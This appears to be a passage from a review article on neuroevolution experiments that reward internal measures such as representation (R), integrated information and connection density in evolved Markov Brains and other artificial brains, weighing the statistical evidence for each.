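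When selection also rewarded performance, the Gamma Index was the measure most closely tied to the rest. In block-catching, rewarding the Gamma Index raised nearly all the other measures, and rewarding those measures raised the Gamma Index. The three successful measures may therefore all have helped by favoring brains with more connections. Such brains have more ways to combine information, which can raise Φ_atomic. Schossau interprets the results similarly, as a benefit of additional selection for "neural architecture and material".

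### Why dense wiring might help

The success of the Gamma Index seems to conflict with Clune, Mouret and Lipson's (2013) finding that penalising connections produces more modular and adaptable networks. Schossau suggests that rewarding sparseness worked poorly because Markov Brains start with relatively little wiring and have to grow to match the problem. A penalty on connections works against that growth from the first generation.

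The fitness formula shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a brain has 15% of all possible connections, and a mutation adds a gate with two inputs and four outputs. This creates up to eight new connections out of 256. If the gate doesn't affect performance yet, its prospects depend on the reward:

| Reward | Change in fitness | Chance of spreading through a population of 100 |
|---|---|---|
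| Gamma Index | +2.7% | about 5 in 100 |
| none | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| sparseness | −1.7% | about 1 in 800 |

The gate is more than 40 times as likely to spread under the Gamma Index as under sparseness. These figures come from the standard population genetics formula, not from the experiment, but they show that a modest bonus can determine whether a brain accumulates the parts it will need later.

This explanation also allows both findings to be correct, because a population might benefit from adding connections early on and from removing unnecessary ones once it has a working solution. The two studies also had different aims. Modularity and adaptability are useful when a network faces new problems, but Schossau and colleagues scored their brains on one fixed task. Clune, Mouret and Lipson used several objectives instead of a single product, which can keep sparse networks in the population alongside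 better performers.

Still, the growth explanation came after the results, and the researchers had an equally plausible explanation for the opposite results in the preprint. There they proposed that block-catching requires adding connections but also quickly removing unneeded ones, so potential brain size and sparseness would both help. The study did not include two experiments that would test the growth explanation better. One would start evolution with densely wired brains. If the Gamma Index helps only because brains start small, its advantage should then shrink or disappear. The other would reward density for the first few thousand generations and sparseness after that.

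### One kind of brain and two tasks

All the runs used Markov Brains with deterministic gates. Schossau expects the results to depend on the type of network and on how easily it evolves. Some measures don't carry over directly to other types of network. For instance, evolution can't change the diameter or the Gamma Index of a conventional neural network with fixed connections, so rewarding them would have no effect. Potential brain size would need a substitute, such as a measure of how much the network can learn.

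The tasks also limit the conclusions, because both require memory and reward a brain for combining information over time. Schossau notes that a simple classifier might have no use for internal representations, and that Φ_atomic might mean nothing in a task that doesn't require integration. Two tasks are too few to show which properties of a task make a measure helpful.

The comparisons also don't account for differences in how long a generation takes to compute. Schossau warns that R and Φ_atomic add significant computation because they have to be calculated for every brain in every generation, and that the computation grows with the size of the brain and the length of its life. Graph diameter and the Gamma Index add little. For someone with a fixed amount of computer time, a slow measure should be compared with ordinary evolution that uses the same total time for more generations, a larger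 population or more runs. If each ordinary run has a 10% chance of finding a perfect brain, two runs have a 19% chance of finding at least one, so a measure that doubles the computing time of a run has to nearly double its success rate to do as well.

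## Later tests of rewarding representation and what they mean for evolved AI

Versions of the first study's text differ on whether rewarding R helped, and 128 runs were too few to settle the question. Douglas Kirkpatrick, whose doctoral advisers were Hintze and Adami, tested it again in a 2021 dissertation with 800 replicates and 40,000 generations instead of 10,000. Rewarding R along with performance significantly improved block-catching (p = 1.88 × 10⁻⁶⁷).

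That p-value leaves little doubt that there is a difference, but Kirkpatrick shows its size only as a gap between two curves. The p-value does imply a rough upper limit on that size. If the test compared the final brains of 800 runs with the bonus and 800 without, a random run with the bonus did better than a random run without it at most about 75% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The clearest figure in percentage points comes from a shorter experiment, with 100 runs per condition and 20,000 generations. Brains got 97.4% of the blocks right without the bonus and about 1 percentage point more with it, which is less than one block in 64. Kirkpatrick does not claim that this difference is significant on its own, and instead stresses that populations with the bonus reached the same performance much earlier.

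The first study therefore probably missed a real effect of R. If the gain is only about a point, 128 runs could easily fail to detect it. The small size of the bonus is a less likely explanation than it seemed, because Kirkpatrick used an even smaller bonus. The dissertation keeps the scoring of Marstaller and colleagues, which makes one bit of R worth only about 1.5 blocks. But it is not an independent replication, because it comes from the same group and uses the same kind of brain and nearly the same task, in a world 16 cells wide that gives 64 cases instead of 80.

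### Which brains benefit

Markov Brains can use components other than fixed truth tables. Kirkpatrick repeated the experiment with four of them, running 500 replicates of 10,000 generations for each. Genetic-programming gates apply a mathematical operation to their inputs, neural-network gates calculate weighted sums, and NEAT gates combine the two. With each of these three, populations with the bonus were ahead on average for at least 80% of the generations. With probabilistic gates, they finished ahead but led less consistently, and the brains hardly mastered the task in either condition. The chart of their average scores only goes up to 38, compared with the 32 correct responses an agent gets by avoiding every block.

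Kirkpatrick also built whole brains out of genetic-programming trees, in which each branching point combines two values into one until a single result remains at the root. A GP-Forest brain has a separate tree for every motor and memory node, while a GP-Vector brain has one tree that processes the whole state of the brain at once. Kirkpatrick compared both with Markov Brains that used genetic-programming gates, and ran 400 replicates of 40,000 generations per condition.

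These brains also had a second task, comparing numbers. The brain has five on/off inputs and must remember how many are on. It sees one number, waits three steps, sees another, waits three more, and then reports which was larger. In this task, R measures what the brain's memory holds about the two numbers and their order.

The bonus raised R in all three kinds of brain, but performance barely changed in GP-Forest brains and improved only slightly in Markov Brains. GP-Vector brains improved significantly in block-catching. Without the bonus, GP-Vector brains had the lowest R and GP-Forest brains the highest, so Kirkpatrick concludes that the bonus only helps brains that struggle to form representations, though three kinds of brain are weak evidence for that rule. Markov Brains with the same gates had clearly benefited from the bonus in the shorter experiment, so perhaps the populations without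 it caught up when they had four times as long.

Fully connected recurrent networks did not benefit. In these networks, every node of one layer feeds every node of the next, and some outputs return as inputs at the next step. Kirkpatrick evolved them under twelve conditions, with 200 replicates each with and without the bonus, and their average performance never reached 85%. Two earlier chapters of the dissertation list recurrent networks among the successes but do not show the results. Kirkpatrick argues that a sparse brain has to grow connections before information can flow, while a fully connected network starts with information everywhere and has to reduce it, so rewarding more representation works against that reduction. Schossau gave much the same explanation for the success of dense wiring in Markov Brains.

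### Concentrated and spread-out representations

Two brains can also have the same R but store the information very differently. In *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018) compared Markov Brains with recurrent networks and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with an extra channel for long-term memory. They evolved 400 populations of each for 10,000 generations on a block-catching task. Perfect brains appeared in 154 runs with Markov Brains, 130 with recurrent networks and 64 with LSTMs.

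For each perfect brain, they measured how much every memory node represented about the block's size, direction and position. They then calculated "smearedness", which is high when a node mixes information about several facts:

$$S = \sum_i \sum_{j>k} \min(M_{ji}, M_{ki})$$

Here $M_{ji}$ is the information that node i holds about fact j beyond what the sensors show. Suppose a node holds 0.2 bits about direction, 0.3 about size and 0.5 about position. The overlap between each pair of facts is the smaller of their two values, so the node contributes 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7 bits. A node that represents only one fact contributes nothing. A second version of the measure swaps nodes and facts to capture how widely one fact is spread across nodes.

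Markov Brains had the lowest smearedness and recurrent networks the highest, by both versions of the measure. When Hintze and colleagues replaced some sensor readings with random bits, Markov Brains coped best and recurrent networks worst. They infer that concentrated representations protect a brain from noise. However, their trend line runs through the averages of only three kinds of brain, which also differ in other ways. For example, Markov Brain nodes are either on or off, while nodes in the other two kinds take continuous values.

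Kirkpatrick found that rewarding low smearedness did worse than selecting on performance alone, although it should help if concentrated representations are better. The test used 100 replicates and 20,000 generations on both tasks. Rewarding high smearedness also did worse. Kirkpatrick then tried a bonus that was largest at a chosen target value. In block-catching, targets of 4, 6 and 10 finished above the control, but 8 did not. That gap is hard to explain, so chance may account for part of the pattern. In number comparison, no target beat the ordinary reward for R. Finding a good target also takes many extra runs, which Kirkpatrick considers extremely wasteful.

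MAP-Elites, a search method by Mouret and Clune, avoids choosing a target. Kirkpatrick set up a grid with R on one axis and smearedness on the other, and each cell kept only the best-performing brain with that combination. A mutated brain competed only with the occupant of its own cell, so a mediocre brain with unusual representations could survive and have descendants. Selection inside a cell depended on performance alone. Each method tested two million brains per run:

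| Method | Block-catching | Number comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on performance | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Selection on performance and R | about 98.4% | about 97.9% |
| MAP-Elites, best cell | 99.7% | 86.7% |

In block-catching, MAP-Elites was significantly better than rewarding R (p < 0.0001), but in number comparison it was far worse. Kirkpatrick suspects that the grid covered too wide a range of smearedness for the second task, which left many cells empty and weakened selection. The comparison is also imperfect because the figures for MAP-Elites are averages for one cell over 100 runs, which may understate what each run found if the best brains landed in different cells. The figures may also overstate performance, because some gates were probabilistic and MAP-Elites would keep a brain that got a lucky score.

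The grid also showed that the best brains had intermediate values of R, between 0.8 and 1.0 bits in block-catching and between 1.0 and 1.2 in number comparison, on a scale that went up to 2. The standard bonus keeps growing with R, so near the end of a run it may reward representation that the brain no longer needs.

### Unfamiliar blocks, noise and fewer test cases

Faster adaptation might have drawbacks, such as producing brains that work only in the exact conditions they evolved in. To check, Kirkpatrick evolved Markov Brains on four pairs of block sizes, each with a gap of two or three cells between the sensors. The bonus significantly improved performance in all eight combinations. Kirkpatrick then tested the final brains on new block sizes. Brains evolved with the bonus did slightly better in three of the eight tests, and the other five showed no significant difference.

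The bonus did not harm generalization, but the brains may not have generalized much in the first place. In a later experiment, brains switched between catching objects of size 2 while avoiding size 6 and catching size 3 while avoiding size 5. The charts of their scores on unfamiliar sizes only go up to 65%, and an agent can get 50% by avoiding everything.

Kirkpatrick tested the effect of noise by giving each sensor reading up to a 20% chance of being replaced by a random bit. Brains that had evolved without noise handled it about equally well whether or not selection had rewarded R. In a second experiment, brains evolved under noise, with 350 replicates at each noise level. Rewarding R produced brains that performed significantly better when tested without noise after evolving (p = 5.95 × 10⁻⁵). Noise makes the task score a less reliable measure of which brain is better, so R may help by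 giving selection a second signal. Kirkpatrick also suggests that rewarding R might favour agents that explore more, but tested neither explanation.

If R can make up for an unreliable score, it might also allow evolution to use fewer test cases. Kirkpatrick drew a new random subset of the 64 cases in every generation and tested the final brains on all 64, with 200 replicates per condition and 10,000 generations. With the bonus and 16 cases, Markov Brains averaged 92.4%. Without it, they needed 32 cases to reach 93.1%. The runs with the bonus took about 1,800 seconds and the others about 2,370, so nearly the same performance cost 24% less computing time. For any given number of cases, calculating R made a run slower, even though Kirkpatrick had found a shorter formula that needs four entropies instead of six:

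$$R = H(S,E) + H(S,M) - H(S) - H(E,M,S)$$

Some of the rewarded R may not have been real, because estimates of shared information from small samples tend to be too high. Sixteen blocks that each fall for 32 steps give only 512 observations, and eight memory nodes alone have 256 possible states. Overestimating R would not affect the performance figures.

Kirkpatrick also withheld 16 of the 64 cases during evolution and tested the brains on them at the end. When the withheld cases were blocks from four neighbouring starting positions, the bonus often improved the result by 5 percentage points or more, provided each generation was tested on fewer than 18 cases. The bonus also helped when the withheld cases were chosen at random, again mostly when the brains were tested on few cases during evolution. It made no difference when the withheld starting positions were evenly spaced.

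The most revealing test hid every case with one combination of size and direction, such as small blocks moving left. Both groups did badly, and the chart only goes up to 40%. These brains had encountered small blocks and blocks moving left, and the bonus had rewarded them for representing both facts, but they could not apply that knowledge to the new combination. A higher R is not the same as the general understanding of the task that Kirkpatrick hoped it would bring.

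### Does the bonus rescue neutral mutations?

The proposed explanation for all these gains is that the bonus preserves mutations that are useless at first but become useful later. Kirkpatrick tested this explanation with 500 replicates per condition over 10,000 generations, using Markov Brains that could combine all five types of gate. The bonus again improved performance, and Kirkpatrick then looked for differences between the brains.

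Brains evolved with and without the bonus differed little in structure. The mix of gate types was about the same, although brains with the bonus had roughly half a gate more on average. A brain needs loops in its wiring to store information, but the share of connections that formed loops through one or two nodes was around 8% in both groups. Longer loops, or better use of the same loops, could still have made a difference.

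Kirkpatrick then followed each line of descent and calculated how much R and performance changed from one ancestor to the next. The distribution of these paired changes differed significantly between the two groups (p < 0.0001). Without the bonus, most changes affected performance alone. With it, changes were fewer, but more of them were large and affected both R and performance.

This only weakly supports the neutral-mutation account. Under that account, arrows should first point straight up, as R rises and performance stays the same, and later point to the right. A mutation that improves both at once doesn't need a bonus to survive, because selection on performance already favours it. Some difference between the groups was also almost guaranteed, since rewarding R favours mutations that raise it whether or not they ever help with the task. Kirkpatrick argues that a change in evolutionary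 dynamics is the likely cause, but concedes in the conclusion that the experiments did not confirm that the reward saves mutations that would otherwise be lost by chance.

A more direct test would be to find a mutation that raised R but not performance, then restart evolution from that point many times with and without the bonus. If the account is right, improvements that build on the mutation should appear more often with the bonus. Another test would be to reward knowledge of an irrelevant fact. Kirkpatrick gives the example of a block's colour and expects that rewarding it would not help, but did not run the experiment. If rewarding knowledge of colour worked as well as rewarding knowledge of size and direction, the benefit would have to come from something other than useful representations.

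### Steering evolved AI by what happens inside it

In evolved AI, selection can act on a system's internal properties as well as on its behaviour. Rewarding R reliably raised R, but whether that was useful depended on the brain, the task and the measure. GP-Forest brains, for example, gained representations without getting better at their tasks. Anyone who steers evolution this way therefore has to keep checking performance separately, because the rewarded measure can rise even when performance doesn't improve.

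Whether rewarding integrated information helps probably depends on the task. Rewarding Φ_atomic, a measure of integrated information, helped in both tasks of the first study. In *The Evolution of Neuroplasticity and the Effect on Integrated Information*, Sheneman, Schossau and Hintze (2019) measured Φ_atomic without rewarding it, in agents that had to learn during their lifetime. The agents had to reach a goal in a walled grid, but the effects of their four possible actions were shuffled, so they had to find out by trial and error which one moved them forward. Only 13 of 200 runs, each 200,000 generations long, produced good learners. On average, Φ_atomic fell as these agents evolved. Random agents could have high values, and good performance required only a minimum level. Rewarding ever higher Φ_atomic would probably have worked against selection for performance in this task.

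R has a more basic limitation, because computing it requires the true state of the environment and a list of the relevant facts. Three facts were enough for the falling-blocks task, but nobody could write a complete list for a system that answers questions or works in an office, and many of the relevant facts would be unknown.

Kirkpatrick proposed adding R to the training objective of deep-learning systems, which might let them learn from fewer examples, but did not test this. R is hard to calculate for large networks because it requires counting how often each combination of states occurs, and in a network with thousands of continuous values practically every combination is unique. Gradient-based training also needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the network's weights, but a count of discrete states changes in jumps.

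Schossau and colleagues turned to evolution in 2015 because nobody could design a brain to rival even a small vertebrate's. Today's most capable networks come mostly from training, which is neither detailed design nor evolution. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, a trained system, wrote correct proofs for five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The failure of hand design is therefore no longer a strong reason to prefer evolution. However, writing proofs doesn't test whether a system can control a body in a changing world, the task for which Hintze and colleagues had recommended neuroevolution.

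None of these experiments tested goals, honesty or safety. R measures how much a brain knows about the falling block, and an agent could use that knowledge to catch every block it should avoid. Evolving honest systems by this method would require an internal measure that tracks honesty, and evidence that the measure still tracks honesty once selection rewards high scores on it.
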